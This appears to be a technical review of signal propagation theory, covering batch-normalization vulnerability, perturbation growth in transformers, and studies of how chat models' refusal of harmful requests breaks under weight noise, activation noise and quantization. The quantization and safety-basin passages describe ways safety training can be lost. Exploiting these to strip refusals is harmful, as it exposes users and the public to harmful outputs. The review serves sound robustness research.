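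Yang, Pennington and colleagues (2019), in *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization*, extended the theory to such networks. In a deep random network, the signals of the inputs in a batch usually become equally correlated with one another. For a large batch, the consequence is easy to calculate. Subtracting the mean removes what the inputs have in common, and dividing by the standard deviation leaves a standard Gaussian value $z$ for each input. The activation turns this value into $\phi(z)$, whose variance across the batch sets the scale of the next normalization. One layer therefore multiplies the squared length of a small perturbation by

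$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\phi'(z)^2]}{\operatorname{Var}[\phi(z)]} .$$

The weight variance cancels, so changing it cannot tune the network to an edge of chaos. The ratio is at least 1 by a standard inequality for Gaussian variables, and it equals 1 only if φ is linear. It is about 1.18 for tanh and 1.47 for ReLU. Twenty normalized ReLU layers make a perturbation about 46 times longer while the signal keeps its size. In a plain ReLU network, the perturbation does not grow relative to the signal.

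Yang and colleagues proved for general batch sizes that gradients in batch-normalized networks grow exponentially with depth, whichever activation function is used. Making the activation more nearly linear slows this growth but does not stop it. The analysis of normalized residual networks showed that skip connections can stop it.

This calculation applies to Kent's random networks because they contain batch normalization and ReLU. Between 8 and 32 layers, their susceptibility ratio grew by 17% to 20% per layer, depending on the number of channels, compared with 21% from the formula.

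The prediction concerns networks at initialization, but Yang and colleagues found that the differences in gradient size between layers became much smaller after a single training step.

### Normalized networks under attack

Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, trained image classifiers with and without batch normalization. These included VGG networks, which are plain convolutional networks, and WideResNets, which have skip connections. One of the datasets was SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. The attack took 20 gradient steps with a limit on the change to each pixel. For ImageNet, they used publicly available networks and counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the top five.

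| Network and dataset | Clean, without → with | Random noise, without → with | Attacked, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, 8 layers, SVHN | 92.6% → 94.5% | 83.6% → 78.1% | 27.1% → 10% |
| VGG, 8 layers, CIFAR-10 | 87.9% → 88.7% | 79% → 73% | 52.9% → 35.7% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 94.6% → 95.9% | 69% → 58% | 20.3% → 14.9% |
| VGG, 16 layers, ImageNet | 90.4% → 91.5% | 60.7% → 65.4% | 32.8% → 22.0% |

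Batch normalization improved ordinary accuracy and reduced accuracy under attack in every case. The drop under attack was smaller in the WideResNet, which is consistent with skip connections limiting the growth of perturbations, but that network was already fragile without normalization. Random noise gave mixed results on ImageNet.

Galloway and colleagues regard these results as consistent with the mean-field analysis, but the effect matches that analysis only in its direction, not in its dependence on depth. If exponential growth were the cause, the harm should increase rapidly with depth. In VGG networks on CIFAR-10, batch normalization lowered accuracy under attack by 15 percentage points with 8 layers, 10 with 11 layers and 12 with 13 layers. Normalized networks with 13, 16 and 19 layers all kept between 28% and 30% accuracy under attack, although the formula for random networks implies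 that six more layers should roughly triple relative perturbations.

Batch size is another difficulty for the gradient explosion explanation. The theory predicts a maximum trainable depth that rises with batch size and then levels off, and the team confirmed this in fully connected networks on MNIST. A greater maximum depth means slower gradient growth, so larger batches should also make networks more robust. But in networks of up to about 25 layers, robustness fell as batch size increased. The learning rate increased along with batch size, so the experiment does not isolate the cause, but it does not support the gradient explosion explanation.

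Galloway and colleagues also propose a simpler mechanism, in which normalization discards information about the size of each unit's signal that can help distinguish clear examples from ambiguous ones. They also report that replacing batch normalization with a penalty on large weights removed the relationship between vulnerability and input dimension in their experiments. This is further evidence that the $1/\sqrt n$ scaling of random networks does not necessarily persist after training.

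### Other explanations and the worst case

Awais, Shamshad and Bae (2020), in *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach*, trace the vulnerability instead to the means and variances that batch normalization stores during training. A trained network normalizes with these stored values because it normally processes inputs one at a time or in arbitrary groups. Adversarial images shift the distribution of the network's signals, so the stored values no longer fit. When they computed fresh values from the batch under attack, the additional vulnerability disappeared.

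Gradient explosion cannot easily explain this, because in a large batch a perturbation to one input grows equally with stored and fresh values. Fresh values probably help by cancelling any shift that the attacked images share. If the attack was designed for the network with stored values, that could also explain part of the improvement.

Another proposal, in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability* (2020), is that normalization makes networks rely more on non-robust features. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) finds that longer training does not make batch-normalized models more robust, and attributes this to the kind of margin they learn between classes. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) again finds that removing batch-normalization layers improves robustness but noticeably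 lowers test accuracy. It proposes keeping the layers but limiting how much each can amplify its input.

A network with lower average sensitivity can still be easier to attack. *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity* (2020) reports that batch normalization reduces both the response of trained networks to random input perturbations and their test loss. Galloway and colleagues, however, found batch-normalized networks easier to attack than unnormalized ones.

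Theoretical work has also separated average from worst-case growth. *Towards Training Without Depth Limits* (2023) showed how to build deep batch-normalized networks whose gradients do not explode. Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues then proved in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (2026) that the steepest slope can still grow exponentially with depth, even with linear activations and orthogonal weights. Orthogonal weights never lengthen a signal, so the growth comes entirely from normalization.

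The proof uses two nearly identical batches, each written as a matrix with one row per example. One matrix has linearly dependent columns. The other differs by an exponentially small amount that makes its columns independent. With suitable weights, normalization enlarges this small independent part layer by layer, while the first batch never acquires one. A linear readout can then assign the two batches to different classes with a margin that does not shrink with depth. In simulations with two units per layer, the distance between such pairs grew exponentially, as predicted. The distance between ordinary pairs of nearby inputs hardly grew, so neither an average over perturbations nor a random sample of them would have revealed this sensitivity.

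Soleymani and colleagues looked for a similar effect in real images, whose pixel matrices are close to low rank. They added noise to CIFAR-10 photographs and classified them with a trained 56-layer residual network that uses batch normalization. Independent noise in every pixel reduced accuracy much more than equally strong noise that changed only the image's singular values and created no new directions. This agrees with their prediction but tests it only indirectly, because the theorem concerns the rank of a batch of examples and the experiment changed the rank of single images. Noise built from an image's own directions also resembles the image, so a network without normalization might tolerate it better too.

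## Signal propagation in transformers and language models

Language models are transformers, networks whose layers mix information between the words of a text, so the theory must also track a second correlation, between different words of the same input. Recent phase diagrams for transformers describe that correlation but not what happens to a perturbation. Several groups have measured perturbation growth directly in trained language models and found that single layers can stretch perturbations strongly, but they did not test adversarial attacks.

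### What attention adds

A transformer splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a vector of $N$ numbers, its embedding. With $T$ tokens, the signal in a layer consists of $T$ vectors $x_1, \dots, x_T$. Each layer has two parts. A small feed-forward network processes every token separately, so the earlier mean-field equations apply to it directly. Self-attention replaces each token's vector with a weighted average over all the tokens:

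$$a_{ts} = \frac{(W_Q x_t)\cdot(W_K x_s)}{\sqrt N}, \qquad A_{ts} = \frac{e^{a_{ts}}}{\sum_r e^{a_{tr}}}, \qquad y_t = \sum_{s=1}^{T} A_{ts}\,W_V x_s .$$

The matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ hold the query, key and value weights. The exponential formula, called softmax, turns the scores $a_{ts}$ into positive attention weights that add up to 1 for each token $t$.

In the fully connected layers of the earlier theory, the weights stay the same for every input. The attention weights $A_{ts}$ depend on the input, so a perturbation $\delta x$ has two effects, which Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, write as

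$$\delta y_t = \sum_s A_{ts}\,W_V\,\delta x_s + \sum_s \delta A_{ts}\,W_V x_s .$$

The first sum averages the perturbations with fixed attention weights. Apart from the effect of $W_V$, this averaging cannot make any token's perturbation larger than the largest input perturbation, though it can copy one token's perturbation to many others. The second sum comes from the change in the attention weights and produces the nonlinear response.

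Skip connections add each block's output to a running signal, the residual stream. Normalization acts on each token separately. As the signal grows, it weakens each new block's effect on a perturbation, as in other normalized residual networks. Normalization also removes the component of the perturbation along the signal, but the skip connection preserves that component.

### Two ways to fail at initialization

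Attention is hard to analyze because a softmax over many random scores may not behave like an average. *Two Failure Modes of Deep Transformers and How to Avoid Them* (Giorlandino and Goldt, 2025) solves this problem for infinitely long inputs with the random energy model, which Bernard Derrida introduced in 1981. The model describes a system with a huge number of states, each with a random Gaussian energy and a probability proportional to an exponential of that energy. Each row of a random attention matrix has the same form, with the $T$ tokens as the states, but the theory has to account for correlations between the scores within a row.

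The query and key weights each have variance $\beta\sqrt{\ln T}/N$, where the constant β sets their scale. If every token has a mean square entry of 1, the scores $a_{ts}$ have variance $\beta^2\ln T$. Suppose first that the tokens are unrelated. The mean of $\sum_s e^{a_{ts}}$ then comes mostly from scores near $\beta^2\ln T$, while the largest of the $T$ scores in a row is about $\sqrt2\,\beta\ln T$. If β is below $\sqrt2$, the row contains many scores near $\beta^2\ln T$, and no single token receives a noticeable share of the attention. If β is above $\sqrt2$, the row contains no scores that large, and the few largest scores dominate the sum.

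If the tokens have an average correlation ρ with one another, the scores in a row share a common part that cancels in the softmax. This leaves a fraction $1-\rho$ of their variance and raises the critical value to

$$\beta_c = \sqrt{\frac{2}{1-\rho}} .$$

For 1,024 unrelated tokens, the critical value corresponds to scores with a standard deviation of about 3.7.

The two sides of this transition correspond to two known failures. Below $\beta_c$, attention averages over all tokens almost equally, so every token receives nearly the same output. In a deep stack this leads to rank collapse, in which all the tokens of an input become the same vector. Above $\beta_c$, attention concentrates on a few tokens, which is called entropy collapse. The sum of a token's squared attention weights is then $1 - \beta_c/\beta$. At $\beta = 2\beta_c$ this is 0.5, the same value as when a token splits its attention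 equally between two others. The initial weights, rather than anything the network has learned, determine which tokens receive the attention, and training becomes unstable.

Skip connections can prevent rank collapse but not entropy collapse. Let $s$ be the strength of the skip connection around attention and $\sigma_v^2/N$ the variance of the value weights. In Giorlandino and Goldt's equations for β below $\beta_c$, with normalization after the skip connection, one attention step gives

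$$1-\rho' = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + \sigma_v^2\rho}\,(1-\rho).$$

With $s = \sigma_v = 1$, each step halves the difference between tokens that are already similar. Preserving half of that difference through 60 layers requires an $s$ of about 9, even without the feed-forward parts, which also make tokens more alike. The required $s$ grows as $\sqrt L$, where $L$ is the number of layers. This matches the $1/\sqrt L$ scaling of layer contributions in deep residual networks.

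The resulting phase diagram plots the query/key scale $\beta$ against the skip strength $s$. Deep transformers are trainable only if $\beta$ is below its critical value $\beta_c$ and $s$ is large enough for their depth. Giorlandino and Goldt tested this on 60-layer versions of BERT, an early transformer for text, using simple children's stories. The equations accurately predicted how similar the tokens became in untrained networks, and networks that started in either collapsed regime failed to train. For inputs of realistic length, the transition is gradual and begins at about half of $\beta_c$. Normalizing the input to each part of a layer, instead of the sum after the skip connection, delays rank collapse considerably. Another remedy is to subtract the average value vector from the output of attention. In preliminary experiments, 30-layer networks with this change trained in regimes where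 ordinary ones failed.

For long inputs, the gradients of the query and key weights vanish at initialization whenever β is below $\beta_c$, even in the trainable region. Training can still start because the embeddings receive gradients through the skip connections, and their first updates break the symmetry between tokens that the gradient calculation relies on. In transformers that generate text, each token receives information only from earlier ones, so the theory's equations describe only tokens late in a long input.

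Training can remove the tendency of token vectors to collapse toward a single direction with depth. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, measured token similarity in GPT-2, a 12-layer language model, on 20 prompts. Similarity here is the length of the average token vector after each vector is scaled to length 1, so it equals 1 when all the vectors point the same way. With random weights, similarity rose from 0.19 to 0.80 over the 12 layers. In the trained model, it started at 0.81 and stayed between 0.76 and 0.87.

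### Why token similarity does not measure robustness

In the theory of fully connected networks, $c$ is the correlation between two inputs, which can be an image and its perturbed copy. In Giorlandino and Goldt's theory, ρ is the correlation between two tokens of one input, and ρ can reach 1 without the model losing any sensitivity to that input.

Suppose $T$ perpendicular tokens of equal length each receive an independent random perturbation whose length is a fraction ε of the token's. Uniform attention replaces every token with the average of all of them. Averaging shortens both the signal and the perturbation by a factor of $\sqrt T$, so the relative perturbation is still ε. The tokens are now identical, but the vector they share is as sensitive to random perturbations as the original tokens were.

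Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026), in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, studied a quantity that does compare an input with its noisy copy. Let $X$ be an input with independent standard Gaussian entries, and let $Y = cX + \sqrt{1-c^2}\,Z$, where $Z$ is independent noise of the same kind. The noise stability of a function $f$ is

$$\operatorname{Stab}_c(f) = \mathbb{E}[f(X)f(Y)] .$$

The measure adds noise to every entry of the input at once. For a ReLU unit, it equals half the correlation map of a random ReLU network. Haris and colleagues note the resemblance to signal propagation theory, although they arrived at the measure by asking how simple transformers' learned functions are.

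For attention, the result depends on the matrix $W_Q W_K^T$. If it is the identity and $N$ is large, each token gives nearly all its attention to itself, and the correlation passes through unchanged. If its entries are independent standard Gaussian variables, each token gives nearly all its attention to one other token, determined by the random weights. The output stays correlated only if the noisy copy selects the same token, so the stability is $c$ times the probability that it does, apart from a constant. This is an extreme case of entropy collapse. A small perturbation switches the selected token with probability proportional to the perturbation's length, and each switch changes the output completely. The average squared change is therefore proportional to the length, not to its square as in a smooth layer, so in the limit the layer has no finite growth factor χ.

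Noise stability also measures how complicated a function is. One can write $f$ as a sum of polynomial terms of increasing degree, and if $w_k$ is the squared size of the terms of degree $k$, then

$$\operatorname{Stab}_c(f) = \sum_k c^k\,w_k .$$

Noise shrinks the high-degree terms most, so a stable function consists mainly of low-degree ones. Haris and colleagues used this to bound the weight of terms of degree 15 or more in GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and Gemma, for inputs of 256 tokens. Their bounds were 2 to 10 times lower than those from average sensitivity, an older measure that perturbs one token at a time. In the three models tested for token influence, five to ten of the 256 tokens each accounted for at least a tenth of the total sensitivity, and the first and last tokens had the most influence.

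High noise stability does not imply adversarial robustness. The slope of $\operatorname{Stab}_c(f)$ at $c = 1$ is $\sum_k k\,w_k$, which for Gaussian inputs equals the mean squared length of the input gradient. Among functions with mean zero and variance 1, linear functions have the smallest slope and the highest stability. A model can therefore be as stable as possible under noise and still be as fragile as Goodfellow and colleagues' linear unit. Haris and colleagues penalized instability under noise to speed up training, and this reduced the training needed for generalization by about 35% on algorithmic tasks and 75% on next-token prediction.

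### Growth across layers in trained models

Papers on chaos in language models use "sensitivity" for three different things:

- **growth across layers**, the stretching of a perturbation on its way through the network for a single prediction;
- **divergence of generated text**, the separation of two texts after a small difference in their starting points;
- **change of the final decision**, such as a wrong answer in place of a right one.

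Farid measured growth across layers in two small language models, Pythia-70M (6 layers) and Pythia-160M (12 layers), whose developers published weights from many stages of training. For eight prompts of 16 tokens, Farid estimated the largest singular value of each layer's Jacobian, $\sigma_l$, and of the Jacobian of the whole stack of $L$ layers, $s_{\max}$. The layer exponent is $\ln\sigma_l$ minus the logarithm of the signal's own growth, so it measures relative stretching. The stack exponent is the finite-time Lyapunov exponent, $\ln s_{\max}/L$, without that correction. The alignment is $\ln s_{\max}$ divided by $\sum_l \ln\sigma_l$. It equals 1 if each layer's most stretched output direction is the direction the next layer stretches most.

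| Before → after training | Pythia-70M | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| Layer exponent, average over layers | 0.75 → 2.32 | 0.59 → 2.17 |
| Stack exponent | 0.87 → about 1.1 | 0.45 → 0.58 |
| Alignment | 0.67 → 0.36 | 0.52 → 0.22 |

After training, a typical layer stretches its most sensitive direction by a factor of about nine or ten relative to the signal, up from about two before training. The stack exponent rose much less because the stretched directions of successive layers became less aligned. In the trained Pythia-160M, the whole stack lengthens the most sensitive perturbation by a factor of about a thousand, but with perfect alignment the same layers would lengthen it by a factor of more than ten trillion. In Pythia-70M, the stack exponent settled within the first 3% of training, while the layer exponents were still rising at the end.

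The signal grows along with the perturbation, so a thousandfold increase does not by itself indicate severe fragility. The reported averages imply that, relative to the signal, both stacks lengthen the most sensitive perturbation by a factor of only about ten or less, before and after training. This estimate may understate fragility, because a few activations in language models are orders of magnitude larger than the rest and can dominate the length of the signal. Even so, the gap between the single-layer and full-stack measurements shows that one cannot estimate a trained transformer's sensitivity by multiplying single-layer measurements together.

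Jaca and colleagues examined the separate parts of each layer in a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion parameters, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The largest singular value of the feed-forward part was above 1 in every layer. The mean squared singular value, which is the trained counterpart of χ, was above 1 everywhere except in the first few layers. A mean-field formula predicted this average well. The feed-forward part multiplies $\phi(g)$ by $u$, where $g$ and $u$ are two linear functions of the token's vector, and then applies a third matrix. Ignoring correlations between the rows of the weight matrices gives

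$$\chi \approx F_{\text{down}}\Big(F_{\text{gate}}\,\overline{(u\,\phi'(g))^2} + F_{\text{up}}\,\overline{\phi(g)^2}\Big),$$

where the bars are averages over units and each $F$ measures the overall size of one weight matrix. The main discrepancies were in the second and third layers. Mean-field averaging can therefore work in a trained language model, but the formula needs the trained weights and measured activations as inputs. The initial variances would not have predicted the result.

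The Jacobian of the attention part also had a largest singular value above 1 in every layer, and it grew roughly as the square root of the number of tokens. Copying could contribute to this, because if every token gives most of its attention to the same one, a perturbation of that token reaches all $T$ outputs and its total length grows by a factor of $\sqrt T$. The entropy of the attention weights was between 40% and 80% of the maximum, far from entropy collapse. Jaca and colleagues repeated the analysis of the separate parts on Phi-4-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, and obtained qualitatively the same results.

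Very small random perturbations to a token's embedding caused a change that grew quickly in the first few layers of the complete network, stayed about the same size through the middle layers and shrank in the last ones. In the middle layers, the size of the change was proportional to that of the initial perturbation, down to the limit of 16-bit arithmetic. The network therefore responded linearly to these perturbations, but this does not show that it would respond linearly to perturbations as large as an attack's.

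Li, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models*, reported almost the opposite pattern in a 40-layer Qwen2 model. Using the input "Cats are animals", they changed one entry of one token's vector by 0.01 or by 1%, and labeled each entry of the layer's output divergent if its change was larger than the original one. They found mostly convergence in the shallow layers and pronounced divergence in the deep ones.

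This "quasi-Lyapunov" map is difficult to compare with an ordinary Lyapunov exponent. The model has 5,120 entries per token, so a perturbation can become up to 70 times longer even when every entry counts as convergent. The map also does not correct for the signal's growth with depth, which was about 32% per layer in the first ten layers and 8% per layer after that. Li and colleagues show the map for one sentence and a few chosen entries.

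Tomihari and Karakida (2025), in *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics*, found exponents close to zero in networks that apply the same attention layer repeatedly. Because the layer repeats, the Lyapunov exponent has something closer to its usual meaning. The networks solved Sudoku puzzles or classified CIFAR-10 images, and the accurate ones had a largest exponent slightly above zero. For Sudoku it was around 0.1 per loop, which lengthens a perturbation about fivefold over 16 loops. Networks built to settle into a fixed state had negative exponents and were less accurate. A language model with the same looped design and 96 million parameters had an exponent of 0.196.

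Normalization kept these exponents low. Tomihari and Karakida proved that the largest singular value of one loop is at most

$$\frac{\gamma_{\max}}{R}\,\big(1 + \eta\,\|J\|\big),$$

where $R$ is the smallest length of a token before normalization, $\gamma_{\max}$ is the largest learned scaling factor, η is the step size and $\|J\|$ is the largest singular value of the attention Jacobian. The relation between exponents and accuracy is less certain. The networks without normalization and those built to settle were too unstable to train fully, so they received only one pass through the data, which could itself explain their low accuracy. The looped networks also lacked feed-forward parts and the restriction to earlier tokens that text generators use. The paper relates exponents to accuracy on ordinary inputs, not to robustness.

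### Divergence of generated text

A language model generates text by predicting a token, adding it to the input and predicting again. A perturbation can therefore grow from one generated token to the next as well as from layer to layer. Jaca and colleagues tested this by adding a random perturbation of length 0.00025 to 0.0005 to the embeddings of a prompt. The model always chose the highest-scoring token, so any difference between two generated texts came from the perturbation.

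About 90% of the pairs followed the same pattern. At first both runs produced the same tokens, and the distance between their hidden states sometimes shrank. Then one run selected a different token, which gave the two runs different inputs, and the distance grew quickly before leveling off. An exponential curve usually fitted this growth poorly, so the researchers recommend reporting both a Lyapunov exponent and the number of tokens before the first difference.

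They also limited how many recent tokens attention could use. If each token could use only itself, the perturbation never spread and the texts never diverged. With very short windows, the texts diverged almost at once. With intermediate windows, the perturbed prompt dropped out of range before it had changed any token, so the two runs had identical inputs from then on. With long windows, the texts diverged, but later than with very short ones. Attention therefore carries the perturbation forward until it changes a token.

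Jaca and colleagues cite work showing that a model's outputs can also diverge without an attacker, because of tiny rounding differences that depend on how a graphics processor groups its calculations. A diverging output is not necessarily wrong, since two different chains of reasoning can reach the same conclusion. Jaca and colleagues measure distances between hidden states or between the meanings of sentences, which do not show whether the final answer changed.

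### Changes of the final decision

Li and colleagues set the 5% of activations closest to zero in every layer of Qwen2 to exactly zero. The model's accuracy on 11,528 multiple-choice questions in Chinese fell by more than 20%. Zeroing a much smaller proportion, given as 0.5% in the text but 0.05% in a figure caption, lowered accuracy by nearly 14%. If the activations were Gaussian, zeroing the smallest 5% would change the signal by only about 0.8% of its length in each layer.

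The effect is surprisingly large for such a small change, but it is weak evidence for chaos. The intervention repeats in all 40 layers, so it is not a small change to the initial condition, and it always removes the same kind of activation. The exponents came from a separate experiment on one sentence, so the results do not show that questions with larger exponents were more likely to be answered incorrectly. Li and colleagues distinguish these benign perturbations from adversarial attacks.

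An attacker needs to change the model's final decision, for example from refusing a harmful request to answering it. For a single token, the decision changes when another token's score overtakes the leading token's. The estimate of the boundary distance therefore uses the gap between the two scores in place of the output, and growth across layers affects only the gap's gradient. The gap can vary as much as the gradient does. When GPT-2 repeated a passage, Farid found that the median of the smallest gap in each repetition rose from 0.36 in the second repetition to 3.63 in the twentieth. If the gradient stayed the same, a perturbation would have to be ten times as long to change the least certain token.

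Divergence of text can help an attacker, because one changed token near the start of an answer alters the input for everything that follows. But an attack has to produce a particular kind of text, and random divergence leads to an arbitrary one. An attacker who can only type text also has to replace whole tokens, and cannot make the tiny changes to embeddings that Jaca and colleagues used.

None of these six papers compares exponents with success under attack. The closest evidence is still Kent's comparison of susceptibility ratios with accuracy under attack in image classifiers. Farid describes it as an open problem whether alignment between layers predicts robustness to perturbations.

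## Whether the theory predicts brittle safety behaviour

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. A refusal is a decision, like an image classifier's choice of label, so a small perturbation might flip it too. Safety behaviour here means this trained refusal, and it is brittle if small changes to the inputs, activations or weights can remove it.

No published paper appears to derive or test a mean-field prediction of this brittleness, but measurements of refusal under random noise and rounding errors are relevant to such a prediction. Any large enough perturbation destroys everything a model has learned, so refusal is especially fragile only if it fails while the model's general ability is mostly intact.

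### Random noise in activations and weights

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, measured refusal and general ability in the same perturbed models. They perturbed the models by adding Gaussian noise to the weights or activations, or by quantizing the models (rounding their numbers to fit in fewer bits). They measured general ability as average accuracy on 11 standard tasks. To measure refusal, they used harmful requests from the HarmBench collection and checked whether each reply opened with a refusal phrase and whether a classifier labelled it as fulfilling the request.

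The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It gives activation noise as a percentage of the activations' standard deviation, and weight noise in σ, the paper's own scale.

| Perturbation | Accuracy on general tasks | Replies with a refusal phrase | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 86.7% | 10.7% |
| Weight noise, σ = 1 | 64.9% | 83.7% | 14.7% |
| Weight noise, σ = 2 | 59.9% | 71.7% | 16.7% |
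| Activation noise, 5% | 65.0% | 83.5% | 14.2% |
| Activation noise, 8% | 60.6% | 76.3% | 20.3% |
| Activation noise, 10% | 56.9% | 68.5% | 25.7% |
| Activation noise, 12% | 51.8% | 44.0% | 23.3% |
| 4-bit weights | 65.3% | 77.2% | 21.0% |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 56.0% | 58.7% | 25.7% |

At low noise levels, refusal is about as robust as accuracy. Weight noise of σ = 1 and activation noise of 5% each reduce both accuracy and refusals by about 4% of their original levels. At 8% activation noise, both fall by 11% or 12%. Refusals fall faster than accuracy only at higher noise levels. At 12% noise, the model loses half of its refusals and a quarter of its accuracy.

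By then the text is deteriorating, and counting refusal phrases wrongly classifies gibberish as compliance. For example, Qwen2-7B-Instruct with 4-bit weights and activations produced no refusal phrases, but it also produced no harmful replies because it could hardly produce coherent text.

Rounding only the weights of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, by contrast, reduced accuracy by 4% and refusals by 11% relative to their original values, and doubled harmful replies. Qwen2-7B-Instruct, however, refused as often as before with 4-bit weights, and weight noise of σ = 2 reduced its refusals by a smaller fraction than its accuracy. Liu and colleagues conclude that safety alignment is fragile under simple perturbations. Their figures show refusal weakening in most settings, but the clearest sign that safety is more fragile than accuracy comes from one quantized model, not from random noise.

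In *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024), Peng, Chen and colleagues moved the weights of four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in random directions, scaling each layer's change to the length of its weight vector. Refusal of 80 harmful requests stayed at its original level for small changes and then collapsed almost like a step function. They called the region where refusal held the "safety basin". In LLaMA2-7B-chat, accuracy on three sets of exam questions changed more gradually than refusal did.

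Sample replies from that model show that either refusal or arithmetic can fail first. After the weights changed by 25% of their length in one direction, the model solved an arithmetic problem but complied with a harmful request. After an equal change in the opposite direction, it refused the request but could not solve the problem. A 25% change is large. By a rough calculation, rounding Gaussian weights to 16 evenly spaced values in groups of 64 changes them by only about 9% of their length.

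### Rounding errors

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested whether the size of a rounding error explains its effect on refusal. Rounding to 4 bits significantly changed the behaviour of two of the three models tested, which had 3 to 4 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-3B's rate of harmful answers rose from 18.0% to 24.2% in a test that started each reply with compliant text. Llama-3.2-3B became more cautious, and the share of adversarially worded requests it fulfilled fell from 45.0% to 34.8%. It also refused more harmless requests in the same style, so it had not become better at recognizing harm. Rounding to 8 bits had no significant effect.

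Kaya then replaced the actual rounding error with six random errors of the same size, three made by shuffling the error values and three by drawing Gaussian noise. In another test, Kaya kept the actual error but reversed its sign. The table gives the resulting changes in percentage points.

| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, harmful answers | Llama-3.2-3B, fulfilled requests |
|---|---|---|
| Actual rounding error | +6.2 | −10.3 |
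| Average of six random errors | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Rounding error with its sign reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |

Halving or doubling the actual error changed its effect almost in proportion. In Llama-3.2-3B, half the error lowered the share of fulfilled requests by 5.8 points, although it hardly changed the model's predictions of ordinary text. The effects of individual random errors on Llama-3.2-3B ranged from −7.3 to +6.5 points, and the three shuffled errors averaged about half the actual error's effect.

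A linear approximation explains most of this. Let $m$ be a model's score for refusing minus its score for complying. A small weight change δ alters $m$ by about $\nabla m\cdot\delta$, so reversing δ reverses the effect, and a random δ has no effect on average. Random changes still flip individual decisions, but the flips roughly cancel if similar numbers of requests lie just on either side of the boundary.

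*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports such canceling flips when the stored activations of earlier tokens are rounded. In Mistral-7B, 4-bit rounding turned 20.2% of refusals into compliance, but enough replies changed the other way that the refusal rate fell only from 35.6% to 33.4%. At 2 bits, which allow only four values, refusal collapsed in several models, falling from 72.8% to 13.4% in Gemma-2-9B.

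Opposite effects in different models can also cancel out in an average. In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026), 4-bit rounding barely changed the average rate at which models refused harmless requests, but the rate rose by 22.4 points in one small Qwen model and fell by 15.2 in another.

Some models refuse far less often after quantization. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, examined 51 combinations of model and number format. In nine of them, the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 points while text quality stayed about the same or improved. The largest drop occurred in Llama-3.2-1B with the 4-bit method GPTQ. Another 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, changed the refusal rate by less than 3 points in every model, so the number of bits does not determine how many refusals are lost. The quality scores are an imperfect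 measure of ability, because the Llama model's score rose by 8.5 points and quantization is unlikely to have made it a better model.

There is less evidence about small changes in wording. *Can Typos Cause Harm?* reports that changes that preserve a request's meaning can make safety behavior unstable, for example by turning unsafe answers into refusals. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) compares safety with general ability in 12 models and finds brittle answers in 32.4% of safety-related decisions, compared with 15.1% of commonsense ones. The models chose between given options, so these results do not measure refusal directly.

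### Where refusal resides in the network

In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied weights from a safety-trained model into a matching model without that training, to find out which weights are responsible for refusals. They used two pairs of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each. Their largest test used 100 harmful requests that the safety-trained model in the first pair refused and the other model fulfilled.

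Copying all the feed-forward weights restored 61 refusals, while copying all the attention weights restored only 8. Part of this difference arises because this model has about seven times as many feed-forward weights as attention weights. Copying the feed-forward weights also made the model refuse 33 of 100 harmless requests.

The most effective group of four feed-forward layers was layers 8 to 11 of 28. Alone it restored 13 refusals, compared with 4 to 11 for each of the other groups, so the effect is only modestly concentrated. The groups also interact, since six of the seven together restored 64 refusals but all seven restored 61. In the second pair of models, no single group restored more than 2 of 30.

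Refusal seems to be more concentrated in the activations. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction largely controls it in each model they studied, though others have since argued for several directions. Other researchers have traced safety to about 3% of the weights, but *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) notes that freezing such regions during fine-tuning does not preserve refusal.

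A change in the refusal direction also does not reliably predict behavior. Kadadekar found that quantization left the direction almost unchanged (cosine above 0.97) even in models that had stopped refusing. In Kaya's experiments, the rounding errors from quantization moved activations along this direction in the expected way, but so did other weight changes that left refusal intact.

### The argument from growth

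Mean-field theory could predict brittle safety behaviour because even slow growth of a perturbation at each layer compounds with depth. Noise that enters at every layer accumulates even if no layer amplifies it. For example, independent noise of 5% of the signal at each of Llama-3-8B's 32 layers adds up to $\sqrt{32} \times 5\%$, or about 28%, if later layers preserve its relative size. This accumulation may be one reason modest activation noise harms language models.

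But such growth affects an arithmetic answer as much as a refusal, since χ does not depend on what the output means. The theory could therefore explain why refusal and general ability decline together under weak noise, as they did in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but not why refusal should decline faster. The growth Farid measured across whole language models was also moderate after accounting for the growth of the signal.

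There is little evidence on depth, and it does not favor the argument. Peng and colleagues found a wider safety basin in LLaMA2-13B, which has 40 layers, than in LLaMA2-7B, which has 32. The larger model also has wider layers, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of depth.

### Why the inference fails for refusal in particular

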